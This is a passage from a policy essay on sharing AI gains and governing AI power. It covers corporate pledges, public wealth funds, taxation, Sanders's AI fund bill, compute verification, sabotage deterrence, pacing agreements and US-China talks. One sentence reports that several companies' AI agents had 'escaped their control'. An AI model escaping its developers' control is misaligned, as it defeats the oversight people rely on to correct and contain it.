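| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit | The nonprofit and investors | Returns above the cap | Everything above the cap | The nonprofit |
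| OpenAI Foundation's stake and powers | The Foundation and two attorneys general | OpenAI and the Foundation, under the attorneys general's oversight | In force; more shares if the price is over ten times as high after 15 years | About 26% of shares in 2025, and control of the board | The Foundation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | The founders and employees together | In force | Four of seven board seats | The trustees |
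| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board | In force; more shares may follow each 50% price rise | 5% of shares, plus up to 2% per step | Not yet chosen |
| Musk's SpaceX share gift | The children, once they own the shares | Musk, until then | The transfer of the shares | Shares without practical control | American children |
| Google's AI Principles | Google | Google | Google's choice of projects | Nothing | Nobody |
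| Meta's support for open models | Nobody | Meta, for future models | Meta's decision to publish | A copy of each published model | Anyone |
| White House pledge | Each company's board | The signatories | Training and testing of models | Nothing | Nobody |

Of the large commitments, the OpenAI Foundation's is the most secure, because the foundation already owns shares in OpenAI and appoints its directors, and public officials oversee it. OpenAI negotiated this arrangement only after two states intervened under charity law. Anthropic was never a charity, so no public official has a similar role in protecting the public's interest there.

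Even the strongest of these arrangements would fail against a company more powerful than the courts, as would the Windfall Clause. A trust that had elected most of the directors could do little if the chief executive had sole control of the engineers and the data centres.

### Are the promises insurance against regulation?

Zuckerman suspects that AI companies support public funds partly to protect themselves. Before Anthropic announced its own fund, he argued that a national AI fund, which OpenAI has also proposed, might shield the companies from regulation and Chinese competition while they struggled to make a profit. A fund could do this without any secret bargain. If a new safety law reduced Anthropic's share price by 20%, the Public Benefit Fund's first shares, valued at the offer price, would lose about $14 billion. Charities counting on that money would have a reason to oppose the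 law.

Görgen makes a related criticism of the White House pledge, arguing that it turned self-regulation into government policy just after several companies' agents had escaped their control. Trump called the document "a form of protection" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

Anthropic presents its fund differently, saying that technology companies commonly promise executives more shares as the company grows and that it is giving those shares to the public instead. It also argues that the fund can pursue work with a public benefit that would not make sense inside a business. The day before the White House lunch, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants no regulation, though a company may also propose a law to shape it. OpenAI's leaders have put more weight on self-regulation.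 Altman told employees that the companies would have to create the new standards body without the government.

A company can be sincere and still benefit from looking generous, so legislators don't need to determine its motives before deciding how much a promise is worth. They could ask the company to support a law that made the promise binding. Anthropic, for instance, could agree to place the fund's shares beyond its board's control and to make the extra 2% automatic. It would lose some flexibility, but the public would no longer have to rely on a future board's decisions.

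## How could the public own or tax the gains?

A company that pledges shares to the public gives only what it chooses. A government could instead tax every AI company or take a stake in each, regardless of what the companies had pledged. The money could reach people in several forms, some of which would also give them control over the AI systems that generated it.

### From cash to capital

Trammell and Ho compare schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives very little. Citizens can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies, but the payment itself gives them no say in what those companies do. Free public services, such as housing and healthcare, give citizens about as little control, and less choice about what they receive.

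A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public services or cash payments. It gives the government shareholder rights in addition to its lawmaking powers, so the fund can vote on who runs a company and still receive dividends if the company moves abroad to avoid tax. Universal basic capital goes further by giving every citizen income-earning assets, so that they vote the shares and collect the dividends themselves.

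This ranking is approximate. As Trammell and Ho point out, a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of scattered shareholders could. Universal basic capital in the form of non-voting shares would give people an income but no say in how the companies are run.

If a government handed out cash and let people choose whether to buy shares, each person would have too little reason to buy them, because wide ownership protects everyone from a few dominant owners, including people who own nothing. People given shares might also sell them when they needed money. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small group soon owned much of the country's industry. A scheme meant to spread power would therefore need limits on selling.

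At the far end of their scale, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen valuable equipment fitted with a "kill switch". The owner could direct the equipment, shut it down or destroy it. Once robots did all the work, people could switch off their machines much as workers now go on strike.

The thought experiment separates legal ownership from physical control. A shareholder whose dividend isn't paid has to go to court, but someone with a working switch could act without one. One person's switch would have little effect, but if a tenth of citizens used theirs together, a tenth of the equipment would stop. However, a hacker who took control of the switches could shut down hospitals and power stations. Trammell and Ho accept that the idea may sound cartoonish.

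### Taxes when wages shrink

Most governments rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most a tax on work could raise as workers' share of income falls. As a share of output, the maximum is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the capital share and ε measures how much less people work when tax reduces their pay. The table uses ε = 0.5.

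| Workers' share of income | Tax rate on labour that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

The United States currently collects about 25% of output in tax. If workers' share of output fell to 20%, no tax on labour could raise that much.

Korinek and Lockwood would instead rely mainly on taxing consumption. A permanent 25% sales tax cuts what people can buy by a fifth, whether the money comes from wages or savings. It therefore works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. Replacing all current American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%. If the government shared the revenue equally, people who spent little would receive more than they paid.

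Economists usually prefer taxing consumption to taxing investment income, which discourages saving. Suppose a 40% tax on investment income cuts the return on savings from 5% to 3% a year. After 30 years, $100 grows to $243 rather than $432, so the saver loses 44% of what the money could have bought. Someone who spends the $100 immediately pays none of this tax. A sales tax at a constant rate takes the same share from both people.

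But a tax on consumption does little to limit concentrated power. A billionaire who spent $10 million on himself and $10 billion on data centres would pay $3.75 million on the first sum and nothing on the second, so he could keep accumulating the assets that made him powerful.

Taxing excess profits would reach more of that wealth. Economists use "rent" to mean income beyond what investors needed to make an investment worthwhile, and taxing it does not discourage investment. If investors put $100 billion into a company and would have settled for $10 billion a year, a company that earns $40 billion makes $30 billion in rent. A 50% tax on the rent takes $15 billion and still leaves them with more than they needed. But rent is hard to recognise. If investors backed four such companies and the other three earned nothing, their average return was $10 billion per company, and the $40 billion was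 a reward for taking the risk.

While people still do most of the consuming, taxes on chips or robots are less attractive because these taxes make useful equipment more expensive. A robot tax could encourage inventors to design technology that helps workers rather than replaces them, but that benefit disappears once human labour has lost most of its value. Korinek and Lockwood see more use for a tax on AI services that households buy, which governments could collect through existing sales taxes.

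They expect even consumption taxes to fail if AI systems, or a few owners with more money than they could ever spend, reinvest nearly everything they earn. The government would then have to tax capital directly, taking part of it each year. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. With different assumptions, it is about 11%. If the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the 11% tax raises almost three times as much at first, but the 4% tax raises more each year after about 13 years because it leaves more capital to grow.

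The model assumes that the government can still collect taxes. An owner with most of the economy's capital would have a motive to refuse to pay, and perhaps the means, which is a good reason for the government to acquire shares early. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public funds as preparation, mainly because shares act as insurance. Shares pay most if AI transforms the economy, which is when wage taxes would raise the least.

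### What Americans proposed in 2026

In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" and a shift of taxation towards capital in its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. The fund would invest in both AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI left open who would pay for the fund, and called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

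Gardels reports that Sam Altman has suggested large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 27. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that in July Altman was suggesting a smaller contribution, with leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity.

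Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the government 50% of the equity in companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. Each company would have to issue new shares to the government, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill (2026).

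Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares. The president would choose them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The directors they put on company boards would pursue aims such as public safety and workers' welfare, even if that reduced profits. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but not pass one alone.

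The bill also requires the new shares to match the existing ones class by class. If this is read literally, Anthropic would have to issue a duplicate of the special share that lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. The government could then deadlock the Trust's choice of directors, so the bill's new safeguard could weaken the one the Trust already provides.

Two features would discourage growth. First, a company with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its equity. The Windfall Clause avoids such a jump by raising its rates gradually. Second, whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a project worth $15 billion. Half of that value goes to the government, so private shareholders put in $10 billion and get back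 $7.5 billion. They would gain only from projects worth more than twice their cost. Companies could avoid this penalty by borrowing instead, but that would make them more fragile.

A tax paid in shares may be legal. The LPE Project, a law and political economy site, cites a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. A court might treat a tax that takes half the votes in a company differently, because those votes carry the power to elect directors.

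Dario Amodei also considered more conventional taxes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggested that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a basic income, though he gave no rates. He mentioned universal capital accounts as another option. For the period before such a reduction, he favoured measures such as insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs.

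President Trump said on 5 June that AI companies could make the public "a partnership in this revolution", Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the AI companies' shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Lutnick's plan is public ownership, while Bessent's is closer to universal basic capital. The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted. Trump had ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but none existed by June 2026, Columbia Gorge News noted.

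Roll Call (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it.

### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices and that a 5% payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A more cautious 4% payout would total $280 billion, or about $820 for each of roughly 342 million people and almost $3,300 for a family of four. The individual payment would equal about three and a half days' pay for the median full-time worker, who earned about $1,200 a week in 2025.

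To pay everyone a typical wage, the fund would need to be about 76 times as large, or $530 trillion, more than four years of world output. If the companies' value rose tenfold, the payment would still be only 13% of a typical wage. Even if Altman's 5% covered the same companies as Sanders's 50%, it would bring in only about a tenth as much, or $82 a person.

The fund might struggle to pay even $820 in cash. The bill does not require it to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half, so the companies would have to distribute $560 billion a year to give the fund $280 billion. That is more than twice what Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate, and Anthropic was still making a loss in the third quarter. For the next few years, the fund would give the public much more control than income.

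### What happened in Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil-financed Permanent Fund since 1982. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to Sanders's bill. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no fall in the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment probably held up partly because residents spent the money locally, which created jobs and offset any tendency to work less. The dividend is far too small to live on, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of an income that could replace a wage.

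Alaska's experience gives more reason to worry about whether the payments will last. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, cutting each payment from just over $2,000 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously upheld the veto, ruling that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year and the governor could reduce it, despite the formula in state law.

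Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal unless voters approve a change, but it does not protect the dividend. During the budget crisis, the state left the principal intact but halved that year's dividend, even though the cut took money from nearly every voter and the state still needed its workers. Still, the state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, so the promise had some value. An AI fund would be safer if a constitution protected its payments as well as its assets.

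Norway's oil fund helps pay for public services instead of sending citizens a cheque, so it is closer to a scheme of free services than to a basic income. Under a rule that parliament adopted in 2001, the government should on average spend no more from the fund than its expected real return, which the government now puts at 3% a year. The rule is a political guideline that parliament can change, so it depends on voters and parties wanting to preserve the fund.

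Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, all of them outside Norway. Norwegians therefore do not depend on one industry, and their government cannot use the fund to run companies at home. If an American fund held half of every large American AI company, it would depend on one industry, and the government could use it to run those companies. Cameron (2026) also objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that Norway and Alaska had rights to the oil that paid for their funds before any company pumped it, whereas AI companies already belong to private owners.

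### Is the state a good owner?

The security expert Bruce Schneier said that a government that owns AI companies would have a conflict of interest as their regulator, because it makes money when they do (Boulard, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*). Voters would have the same conflict as the charities that stand to gain from Anthropic's fund, because a safety law that lowered share prices would also lower the voters' payments.

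The government might also become too powerful. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House AI official, warned that direct ownership could help the government build a system to monitor and score its citizens, according to 鲍's *美国版"AI全民红利"*, a Chinese report on the proposals. Sanders's commission would have some independence only as long as the courts stopped the president from dismissing its members. A president who controlled the commission could influence every large AI company through its board as well as through regulation.

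Companies might also compete less if the same owner had directors on every board. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this when every government-appointed director has the same goals. Weaker competition would raise profits and public dividends, but customers would pay higher prices.

Wilkins and Tucker argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly, so citizens could learn about some decisions that companies now make in private. This benefit is real, but it does not require giving one body half the votes in an entire industry. Several independent funds could each own a smaller stake, or citizens could vote some of the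 shares themselves.

Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Sanders's version would be more exposed to these swings because it would hold only AI companies. It would also base each year's payout on the fund's average value during that year, so if share prices halved, payments would soon halve too. Alaska limits withdrawals from its fund using a five-year average of the fund's value, which spreads the effect of a fall over several years.

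A crash would do less harm if AI had disappointed and people still had jobs. The fund would fail as insurance if AI replaced workers but competition kept AI companies' profits low, because its shares could then lose most of their value just as people needed the income. OpenAI's plan to invest in companies that use AI would give some protection against this, and a fund that owned a little of everything, as Norway's nearly does, would give more.

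### People in countries without AI companies

All of these American schemes would pay Americans. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's paper says that solutions "must ultimately be global", but the wealth fund it proposes is national. Dividing the same $280 billion among the world's 8.3 billion people would give each about $34 a year.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish between sharing the money that AI earns, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build and run them, such as chips and expertise. Shares in AI companies are another option, and would provide both money and some control.

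| What other countries receive | Who has to consent | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments | The paying country's legislature | The legislature stops approving them |
| Access to AI services | The company, its government and the receiving country | The company or its government cuts them off |
| Chips and copies of models | The suppliers, their governments and the receiving country | The suppliers stop sending new chips and models |
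| Shares in AI companies | The owners who sell or give them, and sometimes the company's government | That government freezes, taxes or seizes them |

Payments are the most flexible, because a poor country can spend money on clinics or roads if it needs those more than AI. They are also easy to cut, because the people who would receive them could not vote in the country that paid. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. More than 50 years later, the average was about half that, and total aid in 2024 was roughly $210 billion.

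Access to AI services could spread knowledge quickly and at low cost to the supplier. A poorer country's health ministry could use the same medical AI as a rich country's hospitals. But if those services replaced local doctors and officials, the country would depend more on a supplier that could withdraw them. Having copies of the models and chips in its own data centres would make its access more secure. Distributing them could also spread dangerous abilities, and the country would need new chips every few years to keep up.

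Shares give a country a lasting claim on profits, and a country with money can already buy them on the open market, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does. Most poor countries could not afford a meaningful stake, so someone would have to give them one. Foreign shareholders also rely on the host government to respect their ownership. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. That was an extreme case, but a country that dominated AI could freeze foreign shareholders' assets for much weaker reasons.

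GovAI's researchers also discuss why a leading country might agree to share. It could want allies, larger markets, or other governments' cooperation on safety. These motives give other countries some bargaining power, but a leader that no longer needed customers or allies could ignore them. Poorer countries would therefore do better to negotiate for shares and chips now than to rely on a promise of payments later, because AI companies still want the customers, minerals and electricity these countries can offer.

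## Could rivals credibly agree that none will dominate?

Each of the countries that lead in AI might be safer if they all agreed not to seek domination, but no court could make a great power keep that promise once it had pulled ahead.

### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, concluded that rational leaders sometimes fight anyway because they misjudge each other, since states hide or exaggerate their strength, or because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that if power shifts quickly enough, this lack of trust can cause war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

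Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 points a year for ten years. A war would settle the division for good but destroy 10% of the value. The countries are equally strong today, so fighting now would give each an average of 45 points a year, or 450 in total. A peaceful even split would give each 500, so both prefer it.

Now suppose that better AI will raise one country's chance of winning to 90% next year. From then on, this leader could get 81 points a year by fighting, so it would not accept less, and its rival could count on at most 19. Even if the leader handed over all 100 points this year, the rival would end up with only 271, which is less than it could expect from attacking now. The leader would promise an even split to avoid that war, but the rival knows that the leader would have a reason to break it next year.

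| Leader's chance of winning from next year | Most the rival can count on each year from then on | Rival's best ten-year total without war | Rival's ten-year total if it attacks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 595 | 450 |
| 60% | 46 | 514 | 450 |
| 70% | 37 | 433 | 450 |
| 90% | 19 | 271 | 450 |

The rival prefers war once the leader's future chance of winning passes about 68%. If both countries look much further ahead, the threshold falls to about 61% because one generous year matters less. For very patient states, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys.

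*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that this problem creates a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. Nuclear weapons reduce that risk by making war more destructive. If war destroyed half the value, the rival would gain by attacking only if Δ were greater than 1, which is impossible.

But this assumes that a later war would be just as destructive. If AI would let the leader win next year without any damage, the leader could insist on 90 points a year. The rival would then get at most 190 points by waiting and 250 by fighting now, even though the war would destroy half of everything. A rival that believed the leader would soon be able to win without bloodshed could therefore start a very bloody war first.

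Powell argues that two countries could toss a coin for a decisive strategic advantage even though they cannot share it. Each would have the same chance of winning as in an even war, without the destruction. The real difficulty is that the loser would have no reason to accept the result while it could still fight.

### What could make an agreement hold?

An agreement is more likely to last if it slows the shift in power, gives the weaker side something it can keep, or makes a bid for dominance too damaging to the side that attempts it.

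Slowing the shift does not always remove the rival's reason to attack. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises ten percentage points a year, reaching 90% after four years. The rival could then get up to 496 points over ten years without a war, more than the 450 it expects from attacking. But if both countries look twenty years ahead, the rival gets at most 704 points without a war and expects 900 from attacking now. A slower race gives governments more time to negotiate, but they would still need a lasting agreement.

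| Proposal | What each side gives up | How others detect cheating | What happens if someone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute | Faster progress and some secrecy | Inspections, chip records, satellite images and whistleblowers | The race resumes, and each side still has its chips |
| A joint AI project | Its own frontier project | Members' staff work inside the joint project, but secret national projects are harder to find | The country with the data centres could keep the system |
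| Access or ownership for allies | The leader gives up some control, and allies supply money or equipment | Allies notice if their access stops | The leader cuts off services, and allies withhold equipment |
| Threatened sabotage | Safety from attack for its own AI projects | Spying | There is no agreement to leave, but the threat fails against a well-protected project |

### Could inspectors verify limits on compute?

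Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of what it trained.

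Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 5% of them for a forbidden training run, a random check of 100 chips has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of the misused chips. But if the country keeps those 50,000 chips in an undeclared building, the inspectors will never sample them. To find them, inspectors would need records of every chip from the factory onwards, and smuggling has already left gaps in those records.

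Any limit on compute would also have to tighten over time. If better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs ten times the permitted amount today would fall within the limit in just over two years.

States have good reasons to refuse inspections. Fearon points out that revealing military capabilities can make a state more vulnerable, and an inspector who saw a developer's training methods could pass them to a competitor. Monitoring only how much compute each project used would reveal less, but it could miss a breakthrough that needed little compute.

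North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. A country that left a compute agreement might move much faster, starting a large training run within weeks, because it would already own the chips. But the other members would still have their own chips, so they could respond equally quickly. A limit on compute is therefore more credible than a promise to share power later, because no country has to become helpless while it waits for another to keep its word.

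### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that seems close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, first by hacking them and, if that fails, perhaps by bombing the data centres. They think this deterrence already exists between the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how rivals would escalate.

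Research on preventive war gives this idea some support. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that large, sudden shifts in power usually come from military investments. A rival can deter such an investment by threatening to attack, provided it would notice the investment in time. War becomes more likely when the rival cannot tell whether the investment is being made.

AI research is much harder to observe than a missile base. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warns that governments might miss a real breakthrough or attack a rival over an imagined one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate, but a state relying on sabotage has to act before its enemy crosses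 a line that nobody can identify with confidence.

Powell's condition raises a further difficulty, because the less an attack destroys, the smaller the shift in power needed to provoke it. A state would need to face a shift of about 11 percentage points to launch an attack that destroys 10% of what is at stake, but only about two points if the attack destroys 2%. Sabotage is a believable threat because it destroys little, but for the same reason states might use it often. It also rarely settles a contest permanently, whereas war does in Powell's model. A developer with copies of its code and weights elsewhere could recover from the loss of a data centre.

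The threat of sabotage might delay a bid for dominance by the United States or China, but it offers little to countries that lack the means to attack either of them.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, starting with uranium mining. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

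The Soviet Union instead proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then negotiate inspections. It also refused to give up its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

Each side's plan required the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, and trusted a UN majority that usually sided with the Americans. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons before it could check whether anyone was building more. Stalin already had his own bomb project, so he might have rejected any plan.

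An American offer to share AI with China once China had stopped its own research would have the same flaw. A deal would be more likely to work if both countries made concessions in small, simultaneous steps, so that neither lost much if the other cheated.

### Why Intelsat worked

Intelsat began in 1964 as an international organisation to own and run communications satellites. The American company Comsat initially held about 61% of the votes, but for important decisions it needed the support of other members with at least another 12.5%. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes.

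The United States accepted this because it needed partners. An international satellite call requires a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled theirs. The partners, in turn, needed American rockets and satellites. A country that left would have lost its connection to the others, so membership stayed valuable as long as people used the network.

But Intelsat did not restrain a rival. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a separate organisation, Intersputnik, and the United States kept its military satellites and rockets. Intelsat is good evidence that allies can share control of a valuable technology, but it offers little evidence about whether enemies would give up a decisive one.

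CERN, the European physics laboratory, is another common model for a joint AI project. Its member states share the costs and each has one vote on its council. CERN also publishes its results, which suits particle physics, but publishing research on an AI system that could help design weapons would be dangerous.

### MacAskill's joint project

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat is an underused model for governing AGI, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

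Forethought describes how such a project might distribute power if it became, in effect, a world government. A coalition of democracies would run it, so that the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because if votes depended on population, a country might gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Giving every country one vote would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power as an American.

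Forethought proposes giving authoritarian countries little formal power over the project, but large benefits and "credible reassurances" that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the project's models or attack its data centres.

This runs into the commitment problem again, because China would have to believe a promise from a coalition that might soon be able to ignore it. The promise would be much more reassuring if China kept something the coalition could not easily take away, such as a secure nuclear arsenal or its own advanced AI. But anything strong enough to reassure China would also limit the lead that many supporters of a democratic project want the coalition to preserve.

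### What allies and middle powers could ask for

Some countries can bargain for a share of control because the leader needs their technology, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips. Forethought suggests that countries might obtain a leading project's model weights by threatening to withhold such equipment.

That threat works only while the leader needs the Dutch machines. If the leader's AI could design a replacement within three years, a promise of access renewed every year would be unreliable after that. An agreement that put half the data centres on allied territory in the first year would be safer, because the allies would still hold them when the leader no longer needed the machines.

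Powell recounts a later result of Fearon's, that states can bargain peacefully over sources of power if they make small concessions that each shift the military balance only slightly. Countries could transfer chips gradually in this way, but not a finished model, because a single copy of its weights gives the recipient the whole model.

### Agreements between companies

Companies have an advantage over states, because a government can enforce their agreements. It can also forbid them.

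On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would help with verification, but the letter did not bind the signatories' employers.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

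Amodei added proposals for a law in November, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reported in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

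Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes there might be six more generations of Claude once rapid self-improvement begins. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits come close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Even then, the true delay would be shorter, because developers could keep using their previous models for research.

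Competition explains much of the difference. If capability doubles every month, a company that falls 14 days behind has about 70% of its rival's capability, and one that falls 90 days behind has an eighth. A company can accept the short wait alone, but accepting the long one would be reckless unless its competitors had to wait as well.

### Is pacing a form of regulatory capture?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit. In October he had objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the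 bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

He has a point about the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and training on that scale becomes cheaper every year. Legislators could fix this by raising the threshold regularly or by tying it to the most capable models.

The charge is less convincing for the waiting period itself. A wait before using the strongest models for research would hurt the leading companies more than a start-up. It could still protect the leaders as a group, for instance if the law made it harder for newcomers to join them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Congress can use a company's idea without letting the company write the details. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei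 Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that few people outside Anthropic have welcomed the proposals so far.

### When slowing down is illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

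The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and the fact that several executives publicly supported the same policy is weak evidence of one. If the companies did agree to slow down, a good safety reason might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers for banning competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

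Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same wait on every frontier developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need an agreement. It would also bind a company that wanted to race ahead.

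### What the United States and China have agreed

No government has the authority to make both the United States and China wait. The two countries agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

The American and Chinese governments' written commitments date from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In the American version, the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese version is nearly the same but uses the term "AI". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about AI far beyond human ability. The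 next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

Neither text limits what either country may build. Two days after Beijing published its version, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

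For the November summit in Shenzhen, the most important claims come from officials' accounts:

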